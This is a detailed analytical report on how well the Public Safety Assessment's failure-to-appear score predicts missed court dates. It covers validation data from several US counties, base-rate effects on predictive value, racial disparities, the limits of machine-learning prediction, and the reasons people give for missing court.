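Supervision also complicates the results. Judges ordered it for 39.4% of these defendants, and courts that use the PSA tend to supervise people with high scores more closely. If check-ins help people attend, more people with a 5 or 6 would have missed court without them. After adjusting for supervision, time on release, demographics and differences between courts, Severson and colleagues still found that the odds of attending fell by about 25% with each extra point on the scale. Without adjustment, the fall in attendance from 90.0% to 48.5% works out to a drop in the odds of about 36% per point, so some of the raw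 pattern probably comes from the factors they adjusted for.

### The same scale in other places

The PSA's FTA scale has performed less well in most other places.

| Place | Cases | Missed court overall | Score 1 | Score 5 | Score 6 | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Mexico, two districts | 10,871 | 24.5% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 0.713 |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | 22,387 | 25.1% | 10.8% | 37.6% | 45.3% | 0.664 |
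| Kentucky | 164,597 | 14.8% | 7.5% | 26.5% | 32.1% | 0.646 |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 20,209 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 24.3% | 39.3% | 0.62 |
| Pennington County, South Dakota | 4,570 | 37.2% | 32.9% | 42.7% | 41.4% | below 0.55 |

The Kentucky study is the largest of these. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2018), of the research institute RTI International, used data from the Arnold foundation on people booked into jail in 2013 and 2014. Kentucky had just become the first place to adopt the tool.

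In *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023) scored people arrested in Fulton County in 2017 and 2018, before the county used the PSA. Judges had not seen the scores, so supervision could not have depended on them. The scale separated people at its two ends, but people with scores of 3, 4 and 5 missed court at nearly the same rates (21.0%, 21.3% and 24.3%).

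*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) shows how a change in court procedure can alter the rates. In March 2022, the state's supreme court made status hearings mandatory for defendants not in custody. The cases in the study had 21 such hearings between 2017 and 2021, and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023. The share of defendants who missed court rose from 19.7% in cases opened before the pandemic to 29.7% in cases opened during it. Severson and Ferguson think the added hearings were probably the main cause.

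Across the five places, the share of people with a score of 5 who missed court ranges from 24% to 50%. The rates in the development data (35%) and Montana (47%) fall within that range. A court that uses another court's rates could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even if the scores rank its own defendants well.

Findings also differ on whether recent or older missed court dates better predict new ones. The PSA gives more weight to recent failures to appear. In Bernalillo County, recent failures were the most useful of the four factors for prediction, which supports that choice. In the two other New Mexico districts, Severson and colleagues found that older failures were the most useful and recent ones among the least. Many people have both, so a statistical model can easily attribute the predictive value of one to the other. Still, the difference is some evidence that the national weights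 do not suit every court.

### What counts as a "large" AUC

Severson and colleagues describe their AUC of 0.713 as a "large" effect and "good" discrimination. They use a scale from a 2013 review by the psychologists Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, on which values above 0.71 are large, 0.64 to 0.70 medium and 0.56 to 0.63 small.

The words "small", "medium" and "large" come from a general convention in psychology for describing the gap between two groups' averages. An AUC of 0.71 corresponds to a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists call large. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues explain that Desmarais and Singh based their own ranges on existing criminal justice tools. A high rating therefore means that a tool ranks people well compared with other such tools, not that it is accurate enough to justify jailing anyone. How accurate it would need to be depends on how much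 harm each of the two kinds of mistake does.

Researchers apply the labels inconsistently. In the 2024 Bernalillo report, an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70 counts as "good" and one just below that range as "fair". In the 2025 report, from the same research centre and citing the same review, those ranges are "fair" and "poor". According to *Forks Over Knives*, other researchers set the threshold for an "adequate" tool at 0.70. The FTA scale's AUC was below that in four of the five places in the table.

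New Mexico's score also only narrowly reached the "large" rating. The AUC was 0.704 in one district and 0.700 in the other, both below the 0.71 cutoff. The combined figure is probably higher because one district had both higher scores and more missed hearings. When a pair contains one person from each district, the combined AUC partly reflects differences between the districts, which doesn't help a judge who sits in only one of them. The AUC calculated from the published counts by score is also slightly lower than the reported one, at about 0.706.

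The FTA scale's accuracy is ordinary for the field. A systematic review cited in *Man and machine* found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) summarises a dozen earlier PSA validations. By its version of the labels, the FTA scale was excellent in one, good in six and fair in five, but "poor", the lowest rating, in Pennington County.

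### From scores to decisions

Judges decide about each defendant individually, and an AUC does not show how many of those decisions would be mistaken. Suppose the two New Mexico districts had labelled everyone who scored 5 or 6 "high risk". Of those 1,714 people, about 868 missed court and 846 came to every hearing, so the **positive predictive value**, the share of high-risk people who miss court if released, is 51%.

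The districts could also have drawn the line elsewhere:

| Scores labelled "high risk" | People | Missed court | Attended | Positive predictive value | Share of all missed-court cases caught | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 75.5% |
| 6 | 710 | 366 | 344 | 52% | 14% | 75.7% |
| 5 and 6 | 1,714 | 868 | 846 | 51% | 33% | 75.7% |
| 4 to 6 | 2,914 | 1,308 | 1,606 | 45% | 49% | 72.8% |
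| 3 to 6 | 4,927 | 1,856 | 3,071 | 38% | 70% | 64.4% |

If the court predicts that people with the label will miss court and everyone else will attend, its overall accuracy is the share of all 10,871 people for whom it is right, which is 75.7%. Predicting that everyone will attend is right for 75.5%, or 22 fewer people.

The gain is tiny because almost half of the people with the highest scores attend, so the label is wrong almost as often as it is right. Lowering the cutoff to include scores of 3 or 4 reduces accuracy, because most people with those scores attend.

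When the label covers only scores of 5 and 6, it also leaves out two-thirds of the people who later missed court, who had scores from 1 to 4. People with those scores were individually less likely to miss court, but there were many more of them.

The tradeoff is worse in Kentucky. There, 26.5% of people who scored 5 and 32.1% of people who scored 6 missed court, so about two in three people with even the highest score attended every hearing. Labelling both groups high risk would flag about 24,400 people, of whom roughly 6,700 missed court. Overall accuracy would be about 79%, compared with 85% for predicting that everyone attends. The AUC is 0.646, which differs from both accuracy figures.

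Overall accuracy gives equal weight to a missed hearing and to time in jail for somebody who would have attended. Few people would accept that, so the measure is a poor guide to policy. It is still a useful check on claims that a tool "predicts" who will miss court.

### Positive predictive value depends on the base rate

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses a standard formula from medical testing to show how accurate a "high risk" label can be. It needs three numbers:

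- *π*, the base rate of missed court dates;
- *s*, the share of people who miss court who have the label;
- *q*, the share of people who attend who have the label.

Among all defendants, a fraction *sπ* have the label and miss court, while *q*(1 − *π*) have the label and attend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first fraction divided by the sum of both:

PPV = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *q*(1 − *π*))

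The **likelihood ratio** is *s*/*q*. It measures how much more common the label is among people who miss court than among people who attend. With it, the formula becomes a simple multiplication of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × (*s*/*q*)

For scores of 5 and 6 in New Mexico, *s* is 868/2,659, or 32.6%, and *q* is 846/8,212, or 10.3%, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.2. Without the score, the odds of missing court are 2,659 to 8,212, or 0.32. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives about 1.03, which is a probability of 51%.

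By the same formula, the label is right at least half the time only if the likelihood ratio is at least (1 − *π*)/*π*. This minimum rises as the outcome becomes rarer.

| Outcome | Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 50% | Actual likelihood ratio | Actual PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed court, New Mexico districts | 24.5% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 51% |
| Missed court, Bernalillo County | 25.1% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 40% |
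| Missed court, Fulton County | 16.4% | 5.1 | 1.9 | 27% |
| Missed court, Kentucky | 14.8% | 5.8 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Violent re-arrest, Pollanen's example | 3% | 32 | about 2 to 6 | about 6% to 16% |

The missed-court rows use the published counts and treat scores of 5 and 6 as the "high risk" label. The last row covers rare violence, the subject of Pollanen's main results, where typical base rates are 2% to 5% and the label is wrong most of the time. Pollanen states that the limits are much less severe for common outcomes. In one of these four places, missed court dates are common enough for the label to be right 50% of the time. Raising that to 75% would take a likelihood ratio of more than 9, about three times the score's actual ratio.

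According to the formula, when courts reduce missed hearings, the positive predictive value falls if the likelihood ratio stays the same. If the New Mexico districts cut their base rate to 10% with the ratio still at 3.2, the positive predictive value would fall from 51% to 26%. The AUC could stay the same, which is one reason Pollanen considers it misleading when reported alone.

Pollanen also proves that recalibration cannot solve the problem. A county can replace national rates with local ones, so that a score of 5 correctly stands for a 50% chance of missing court instead of 35%. This gives judges a better estimate, but the same people are still above the cutoff, and the same share of them will attend court.

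### Accuracy for different racial groups

The New Mexico study cannot show whether the score works equally well for different racial groups. Race was missing for 64.6% of the sample, and the rest included only 78 people recorded as Black.

In Kentucky, the FTA scale ranked white defendants by risk more accurately than Black defendants, with AUCs of 0.655 and 0.612. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues traced the difference to the low scores. Among people who scored 1, 11.4% of Black defendants and 6.7% of white defendants missed court. The gap was smaller at 2, and there was no significant difference at 3 or above. So low scores understated how often Black defendants missed court.

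In Bernalillo County, however, Severson and Ferguson found no significant difference in missed hearings between Hispanic, white, Native American and Black defendants with the same score. This supports their claim that the scores are well calibrated. They also cite the groups' similar AUCs, which ranged from 0.659 to 0.665, but these cannot show calibration because they measure only ranking within each group. DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues found no significant difference at any single score in Fulton County either, although they put everyone who was not white into one category.

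The worst case is Pennington County, where the score was "good" at ranking white defendants but "poor" at ranking Native Americans, who made up 63% of the sample.

| FTA score | White defendants who attended | Native American defendants who attended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84.2% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 62.4% | 55.2% |
| 6 | 53.3% | 59.7% |

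Native American defendants with the *lowest* score were the most likely to miss court. Zottola and colleagues advise the county not to use FTA scores to set release conditions, and to use them, if at all, only to offer voluntary help with getting to court. Missing records may explain part of the pattern. The county's system let staff enter either a missed hearing or a new arrest for each case, but not both, so the data omit some missed hearings by people who were also arrested. Such people are more common at high scores, which would make high-scoring defendants look more likely to attend court than they were. The missing records less easily explain why more than half of the roughly 200 Native Americans with a score of 1 missed court.

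Zottola and colleagues report that the link between FTA score and missed hearings differed by race in five of the eight earlier validations that tested for a difference. The differences do not consistently favour one group.

Even a score that means the same for every group can make more mistakes about one of them. Labelling scores of 5 and 6 "high risk" in Kentucky gives these approximate results:

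| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed court overall | 17.0% | 14.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 28% |
| Share of attenders labelled high risk | 18% | 12% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The label is about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. But among defendants who would attend every hearing, Black defendants are about one and a half times as likely as white defendants to receive it.

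This is partly arithmetic. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), a critique of the PSA, describes a conflict between calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ between groups. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) shows why. Suppose a label has a PPV of 50% in two groups and catches a third of the people who miss court in each. If 20% of one group miss court, the label must also apply to about 8% of that group's attenders. If 30% of the other group miss court, it must apply to about 14% of theirs. Equalising those shares would require unequal PPVs or unequal catch rates.

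The critique suggests adding race to the PSA where the law allows, because the Kentucky data indicate that this would improve prediction. Adding race would correct the low scores that understate Black defendants' rates, but only by raising people's predicted risk because they are Black, which many would find worse than the original error.

### Why heavier policing can make a score less accurate

Pollanen offers another explanation for unequal accuracy, called the "Surveillance Ceiling". Tools like the PSA add up marks on a person's record. If police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods, residents there collect more marks without being more likely to do what the tool predicts. Their marks are then weaker evidence, and even the best cut-off labels them less reliably.

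Pollanen's numerical example compares a lightly policed group with a heavily policed one. Both have a 3% rate of violent re-arrest, and each person can have up to ten marks. People who will be violent have the same distribution of marks in both groups. Among everyone else, each mark has a 15% chance of appearing in the lightly policed group and a 35% chance in the heavily policed one. The same cut-off correctly labels 62.4% of violent people in both groups, but it wrongly labels as violent 1.1% of the others in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed one. As a result, 64% of the people labelled violent in the lightly policed group will be violent, compared with 11% in the heavily policed group.

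The size of that gap depends on the assumptions. The most questionable assumption is that policing adds marks only to the records of people who will not offend. When Pollanen relaxes this assumption moderately, the gap in positive predictive value shrinks from sixfold to fivefold. It could shrink further if heavy policing added many more marks to the records of people who do offend.

The argument plausibly extends to missed court dates. People with more arrests tend to have more convictions and pending charges. They also tend to have more past failures to appear, because only people with court cases can miss court. But the effect in Pollanen's model grows with the number of marks, and the FTA scale has four factors instead of ten, so the effect may be smaller.

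The likelihood ratios in Kentucky, 1.8 for Black defendants and 2.3 for white defendants, differ in the direction Pollanen predicts, but by far less than in the example. They do not show that policing is the cause, because Black defendants with short records also missed court more often than white defendants with similar records, which would lower the ratio for Black defendants regardless of how the police behaved.

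### Are the scores close to chance?

Calling these scores "close to chance" could mean that the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, or that the score carries no information. Whether the description is fair depends on the meaning.

Predicting whether one person will attend court is a coin toss at scores of 5 and 6 in New Mexico, where about half of the people with those scores attended. The group estimate is fairly precise. With 1,004 people at a score of 5, the attendance rate is probably between 47% and 53%. But that precision does not help a judge tell which half a particular defendant belongs to. A higher score can even make the outcome harder to guess. A judge who knows nothing about a New Mexico defendant can guess "will attend" and be right about 76% of the time. Once the judge learns that the score is 5, either guess is right about half the time.

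If the phrase means that the scores carry no information, it is wrong about these same scores. About 419 of 1,714 people picked at random in the districts would have missed court. Of the 1,714 people who got the label, 868 did, roughly twice as many. The ranking is also clearly better than chance. In pairs of one person who missed court and one who didn't, the person who missed had the higher score about three times as often as the lower one. The lowest scores are informative about individuals too. Nine in ten people with a score of 1 attended every hearing, so a judge who releases someone with that score expecting them to attend will usually be right.

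The gain in overall accuracy, from 75.5% to 75.7%, shows only that the score rarely makes "will miss court" the better guess. A score could separate people with a 5% risk from people with a 45% risk, which would be very useful for deciding who needs a reminder or a lift to court, and still add nothing to accuracy on this measure, because both risks are below 50%.

In Pennington County, the AUC was below 0.55, and attendance ranged only from 57% to 69% across the whole scale.

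## Why better models do not remove the error

About half of the New Mexico defendants who scored 5 missed court, and the score could not be used to distinguish them from the half who appeared. A better model might separate some of them, because the FTA scale adds up points for four facts, while modern machine learning can search thousands of facts for patterns that nobody thought to look for. But any model that works from defendants' records must give the same forecast for two people with identical records, even if one comes to court and the other does not.

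**Irreducible error** is the error that even the best possible model would make with a given set of inputs. A better algorithm cannot reduce it, though better inputs sometimes can.

### The lowest error a set of inputs allows

Let *x* be all the data a model has on a defendant, such as age, charge and past missed hearings. Let η(*x*) be the probability that a released person with record *x* misses court, and *p* the model's forecast of that probability. Error is often measured as the squared gap between *p* and the outcome, where missing a hearing counts as 1 and attending every hearing counts as 0. If the forecast is 30%, the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 for someone who misses court and 0.3² = 0.09 for someone who attends.

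People with record *x* miss court with probability η and attend with probability 1 − η, so their expected squared error is:

η(1 − *p*)² + (1 − η)*p*² = η − 2η*p* + *p*²

Adding and subtracting η² splits this into two parts:

η(1 − η) + (*p* − η)²

The second part, averaged over all defendants, is the model's own error. It is never negative, and it is zero if every forecast equals the true probability for that record. The first part does not contain *p*, so no model that uses *x* can have an expected squared error below the average of η(1 − η).

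*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls the second part "learning error", which more training cases or a better algorithm can shrink. Reducing the first part requires changing the task, either by giving the model different inputs or by using it to predict a different outcome.

The minimum average squared error is highest when the outcome is most uncertain. It is 0.25 for people with a 50% chance of missing court and 0.09 for people with a 10% chance, and it is zero only when the record fully determines whether someone will attend. Yes-or-no predictions also have a minimum error rate. If 30% of people with the same record miss court, the most accurate prediction is that each of them will attend, which is wrong for 30% of them.

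### What the New Mexico score accounts for

Suppose a judge in the two New Mexico districts knew only the base rate and forecast a 24.5% chance of a missed hearing for everybody. The squared error would be 0.245 × 0.755, or 0.185. If the judge instead used the observed rate for each score, the error would be as follows:

| FTA score | Share of defendants | Missed court | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
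| 1 | 26% | 10.0% | 0.090 |
| 2 | 28% | 16.8% | 0.140 |
| 3 | 19% | 27.2% | 0.198 |
| 4 | 11% | 36.7% | 0.232 |
| 5 | 9% | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| 6 | 7% | 51.5% | 0.250 |
| Everyone | 100% | 24.5% | 0.165 |

The score lowers the error from 0.185 to 0.165, so it accounts for about 11% of the variation in who missed court. The average forecast was about 33% for people who missed court and about 22% for people who attended. The gap between these averages is also about 11 percentage points, because for a calibrated score it always equals the share of variation that the score accounts for.

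Even a score that sorts defendants perfectly by risk can account for far less than 100% of the variation, so 11% should not be read as a grade out of 100. Suppose half the defendants in a county have a 5% chance of missing court and the other half have a 45% chance. The second group is nine times as likely to miss court, but a score that sorts the two groups perfectly would account for only 21% of the variation, because most of the uncertainty is about what each person will do given their risk. The percentage also depends on how common the outcome is. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, this makes such percentages hard to compare between outcomes that are not equally common.

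The table applies to a court that knows its own rates. If the court instead used the rate from the PSA's development data, it would forecast 35% for people who score 5, when their true rate is 50%. That would add 0.15², or about 0.02, to the squared error of 0.25 for that group. The court can remove this learning error by collecting local data, but the 0.25 would remain.

### Why the floor may be lower than 0.165

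The error floor of 0.165 applies to a model whose only input is the six-point score. The full court record has more detail, such as whether someone has two recent failures to appear or nine. A model that used the full record could do better, and it could not do worse if it learned the true probabilities, so the floor for the full record is at most 0.165.

The lowest error a model could reach depends on how much people with the same score differ in their real chances of missing court. Suppose that half of those who score 5 have a 30% chance of missing court and half have a 70% chance. The group would still miss court half the time. A model that could distinguish the two halves would reduce the squared error only from 0.25 to 0.21, even though their risks differ widely. At the extreme, half might be certain to attend and half certain to miss court. A model that could tell them apart would make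 no errors, but the published attendance rates would be the same.

The rates by score therefore do not establish how predictable these defendants are, but they do show how much variation in risk a better model would have to detect. To halve the error, from 0.165 to about 0.08, it would have to detect that the true risks of people with the same score typically differ from their group's average by almost 30 percentage points. If everyone with the same score had the same risk, even a perfect model could not raise the AUC above 0.706, the value calculated from the published counts.

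### Where the remaining error comes from

Much of the best evidence on sources of prediction error comes from outside the courts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams competed to predict how children's lives would turn out. The teams used data from a long-running study of American families whose children were born around 2000, with 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine. One of their six tasks was to predict school grades at fifteen.

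Salganik and colleagues found that, across six outcomes, the best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The best model for grades accounted for 19% of the variation among children outside the training data. The size of the error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the technique.

That pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the teams had reached the limits of the data. They had data on only 2,121 children, so some of the error was probably learning error that all the techniques shared. To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or much worse than the winning model forecast. The lead interviewer in each conversation did not know the child's forecast or actual grades.

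Some of the surprises came from events after the forecast. Charles, who attended school online, was forecast a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but earned 1.75, because that term he was working in the basement, where he often played video games instead. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. Courts have the same problem over a shorter period. Staff produce the score soon after arrest, so it can't reflect whether a defendant will fall ill or lose a lift on the morning of a hearing months later.

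Other facts existed at the time but nobody had recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activity, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents provided an address near a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04. The PSA likewise has no entry for a relative who makes sure that a defendant gets to court. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra facts that they thought would have greatly improved the forecasts, and what mattered differed from family to family.

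Coarse measurement makes different people look alike. When Hennessey was nine, she was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from a child whose mother was merely distant. The FTA scale similarly treats alike everyone with "two or more" recent failures to appear, and it counts a single failure the same whether the person deliberately disappeared or was in hospital.

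Errors in the outcome record add to the measured prediction error. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, separate them from errors in the inputs and from true chance. If clerks entered the wrong outcome for 5% of defendants, a model that predicted every outcome correctly and with complete certainty would still appear wrong about 5% of them, for a squared error of 0.05. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found 99% agreement between the court's database and their own checks by hand, so simple data-entry mistakes would account for at most 0.01 of the 0.165 error there. Recording errors could matter much more in a place like Pennington County, where the software left out some missed hearings.

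Even accurate records count a missed court date as a failure to appear when the summons never arrived, so the model has to predict postal errors as well as the defendant's behaviour.

### Do more complex models do better on court records?

If the current tools had a lot of learning error, a more powerful model using the same records should beat them easily. Jung and colleagues tested something close to this. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, used 165,000 non-violent cases from a large city. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the forecasts of many decision trees, on 64 facts about each defendant and case. They then built a points scale from just two, age and past failures to appear:

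| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

The points are the coefficients of a logistic regression, rescaled so that the largest is 10 and then rounded to whole numbers. A 22-year-old who has missed one court date has 12 points and a 40-year-old who has missed one has 8, so a court using a cutoff of 10.5 would release the older defendant and set bail for the younger.

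At every cutoff, the two-factor scale gave nearly the same trade-off between releases and missed hearings as the random forest, which used 62 additional facts. However, Jung and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened whenever a rule disagreed with the judge. They used a fairly simple statistical model, which may have understated some of the forest's advantage. Their conclusions held up when they assumed that judges had acted on information missing from the data.

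They also offer a mathematical reason why simplifying costs so little. Suppose a full model's scores follow a bell curve among people who miss court and another of the same width among people who attend. Dropping factors and rounding points then acts like random noise added to each person's score. If γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group, the simple rule's AUC is:

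AUC<sub>simple</sub> = Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(AUC<sub>full</sub>) / √(1 + γ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. If the full model has an AUC of 0.75 and γ is 0.2, the simple rule's AUC is 0.73. If the noise is as large as the spread of the scores (γ = 1), the simple rule's AUC is still 0.68. Removing noise with a γ of 0.2 from the New Mexico score would raise its AUC only from 0.713 to 0.731.

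Complex models predict better than simple rules on some data. Jung and colleagues found that random forests had an average AUC of 0.92 on 22 datasets about other subjects, compared with 0.87 for rules with up to five factors. Random forests could therefore find complex patterns where the data contained them, but the bail records seem to have contained few.

Berk, Bleich and colleagues (2018), in *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court*, reached a more favourable verdict on complexity. They worked with 41 predictors, mostly from criminal records, in a city where about 40% of released defendants missed court. They compared ordinary logistic regression with a "kernel" version that can pick up complicated curves and combinations of factors, and counted a false alarm as twice as costly as a missed absence. On about 500 test cases the results were:

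| | Logistic regression | Kernel method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed court, as predicted | 6 | 67 |
| Missed court, predicted to attend | 192 | 141 |
| Attended, as predicted | 300 | 239 |
| Attended, predicted to miss court | 2 | 57 |
| Correct predictions | 306 | 306 |
| Cost, with false alarms counted twice | 196 | 255 |

Berk and colleagues call the kernel method far more accurate because it caught about a third of the absences, while logistic regression caught 3%. But both models made 306 correct predictions, and logistic regression did better under the chosen error weights. This comparison is approximate because the kernel column adds up to 504 people. The kernel model was tuned to produce about two undetected absences for every false alarm, rather than to minimize the total weighted error. Logistic regression would also have caught more absences with a lower cutoff.

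Neither model was very useful. Predicting that everyone would attend would have been correct for 302 of the 500 people in the logistic regression test. Berk and colleagues blame the inputs, which included almost no information on transport, childcare or work. They considered their forecasts "seriously compromised from the start".

Research on reoffending, a different outcome, supports the same conclusion. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. A later study, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), largely replicated this result. Participants who received feedback after each answer were right 64% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a new logistic regression. We would expect such different methods to perform similarly if they were all near the lowest achievable error, but people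 and models might also be making the same avoidable mistakes.

### Recent tests

These studies are old by machine learning standards. More recently, Steging and Zbiegień trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost to predict missed court dates in 90,732 Pennsylvania cases (*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, 2026). XGBoost, a standard choice for data in tables, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

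Steging and Zbiegień measured the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among released defendants, all three types of model scored between about 0.10 and 0.115, with the best XGBoost model at 0.115 and the best logistic regression at 0.109. XGBoost came first under four of the five ways of preparing the training data and last under the other, but the gaps between the three were always below 0.01. The correlations are low partly because missed court dates were rare, with only 3.8% of all defendants in the data failing to appear. At that base rate, a label that flagged 65% of the defendants who missed court and 35% of those who attended would have a correlation of only about 0.12.

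The forecasts depended more on how detained defendants are counted than on the type of model. People in jail nearly always "appear", because guards bring them to court. A developer can count those appearances like any others, assume that everyone in jail would have missed court, leave detained defendants out, or estimate their behaviour from similar people who were released. No algorithm can determine which assumption is right, because there is no record of what detained defendants would have done if released. Steging and Zbiegień were studying this problem and did not try to build the most accurate model, so more accurate forecasts from such records may be possible.

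In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on clerks' notes and case details from a mid-sized US city. It predicts which of 20 events, such as a guilty plea or a bond decision, will happen at the next proceeding, but the 20 do not include a missed appearance. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1, the transformer scored 0.57, slightly lower than the 0.59 scored by an older kind of network with the same inputs. Random guesses scored 0.18.

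More information seems to have helped more than the newer design. A simple network given only the facts available at the first proceeding scored 0.49 when it predicted how a case would end. The transformer, given the case history up to the point of prediction, scored 0.57. Because the models differ in both design and inputs, this comparison cannot separate the two effects, but the transformer had the advantage of months of events that no judge can know about when deciding bail.

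None of these studies tested whether a current large language model could forecast attendance from a defendant's file. *Man and machine* finds that advanced machine learning is rare in real-world crime risk assessment, and that such methods gain most from text, audio and video, which points scales do not use. A court file may contain a police report, a lawyer's letter or a clerk's note about why somebody missed an earlier hearing. A model that reads those documents has different inputs from one that counts past absences, so its minimum error may be lower. The older results do not measure that difference, so they do not establish the limit of what AI can do.

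### How new inputs could lower the floor

The right inputs can make predictions of life outcomes much more accurate. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used a study of British people born in 1958, who at eleven had written short essays imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into numbers, then combined these with teachers' assessments and genetic data. Together they accounted for 38% of the variation in how much education people eventually completed. A model given the kind of survey data used in the Fragile Families Challenge did only about as well as the models in that competition.

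Yan and Rahal take such progress as a reason not to call people's lives unpredictable. They would reserve "irreducible" for error due to true chance, and argue that nobody can know how much of the present error that is. Lundberg and colleagues use the word for whatever error a given set of inputs leaves unexplained. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum error for the PSA's inputs depends on those inputs, and better ones may lower it. But a judge has to decide with the information in the courtroom, and whether a missing fact could have been known makes no difference to that decision.

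Adding inputs also makes risk harder to estimate from past cases. Adding 20 yes-or-no facts to the four FTA factors would raise the number of possible combinations from 24 to about 25 million, but the PSA's developers had fewer than 750,000 usable cases. Most combinations would have no past defendants, so the model would have to estimate their risk from people with similar records. Irreducible error would fall, but learning error could rise by more.

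Some improvements would reduce privacy only slightly. Courts already know roughly how many hearings each type of case takes, and could include this in a forecast. They could also correct wrong entries or record past absences in more detail, though noting that someone missed court because of a hospital stay puts part of their medical history in a criminal file. Including race would raise legal problems, and Jung and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to their random forest.

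The inputs that might improve predictions most are also more intrusive. Phone location data could show whether someone usually keeps appointments, and messages or bank records could show whether they have a way to get to court or plan to leave. Collecting this data would mean searching the private lives of legally innocent people, most of whom would attend anyway. If defendants could refuse, the court would have to decide whether to hold a refusal against them. The data also might not help, since interview answers about work and housing did not improve the PSA's predictions.

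Even complete data on a defendant at the time of arrest would miss whatever happened afterwards. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) suggested, in an earlier version, that forecasts might escape the general pattern of poor accuracy if past outcomes are a good guide to future ones, or if they look only a short time ahead, such as a day. Pretrial scores already rely on past missed hearings. A forecast made the day before a hearing could also take account of a new job, an illness or an unanswered phone call, and would probably be more accurate. By then the judge has already decided on bail, but the court still has time to ring the defendant or arrange a lift.

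## Why people miss court and what helps them attend

A phone call the day before a hearing can help someone who has forgotten it, but not someone who has left the state. Court records rarely include the reason for an absence, so researchers have mostly had to ask the people who missed court.

### The reasons people give

In 2024 a polling firm asked 2,016 US adults whether they or someone in their household had ever had a court case. Of those who had, 19% reported a missed date. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Court Reminders Have Broad Bipartisan Support* (2025) gives the main reasons for the most recent one:

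| Main reason | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Forgot about the hearing | 37% |
| Couldn't get off work or had other obligations | 18% |
| Didn't receive notice or updates | 8% |
| Couldn't get a ride | 8% |
| Afraid of going to jail | 8% |
| Found the information confusing | 5% |
| Something else | 9% |
| Don't remember | 7% |

The poll doesn't list childcare or illness separately, so they presumably fall under "other obligations" or "something else". It also covers civil, family and traffic cases, and people may forget a traffic hearing more easily than a felony one.

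The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, surveyed a group more like the people courts score: 432 people arrested on failure-to-appear warrants in Jefferson County, Kentucky, and Salt Lake County, Utah. *Failure to Appear in Court* (Currin, 2026), a review for Dane County, Wisconsin, summarises the results, which the institute published in 2025. The most common reasons were again forgetting the date and not knowing about it, followed by lack of transport and not understanding the pretrial process. About half of respondents had at least some difficulty finding transport, about half of those with jobs had difficulty getting time off, and 68% of those with dependants had trouble arranging care. Most respondents (79%) gave two or more reasons. Deliberate avoidance was the least common reason, though people with more serious charges reported it more often.

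These problems can combine. Safety and Justice Challenge's *Understanding Court Absence and Reframing "Failure to Appear"* (2023) reports interviews with 50 people in Lake County, Illinois, 46 of whom were in jail for missing court at the time. According to Currin's summary, 68% described everyday responsibilities and troubles, such as night shifts, a newborn, illness or a house move. Just over half had practical problems, such as no ride or no password for a video hearing, and 28% described fear or other emotional reactions.

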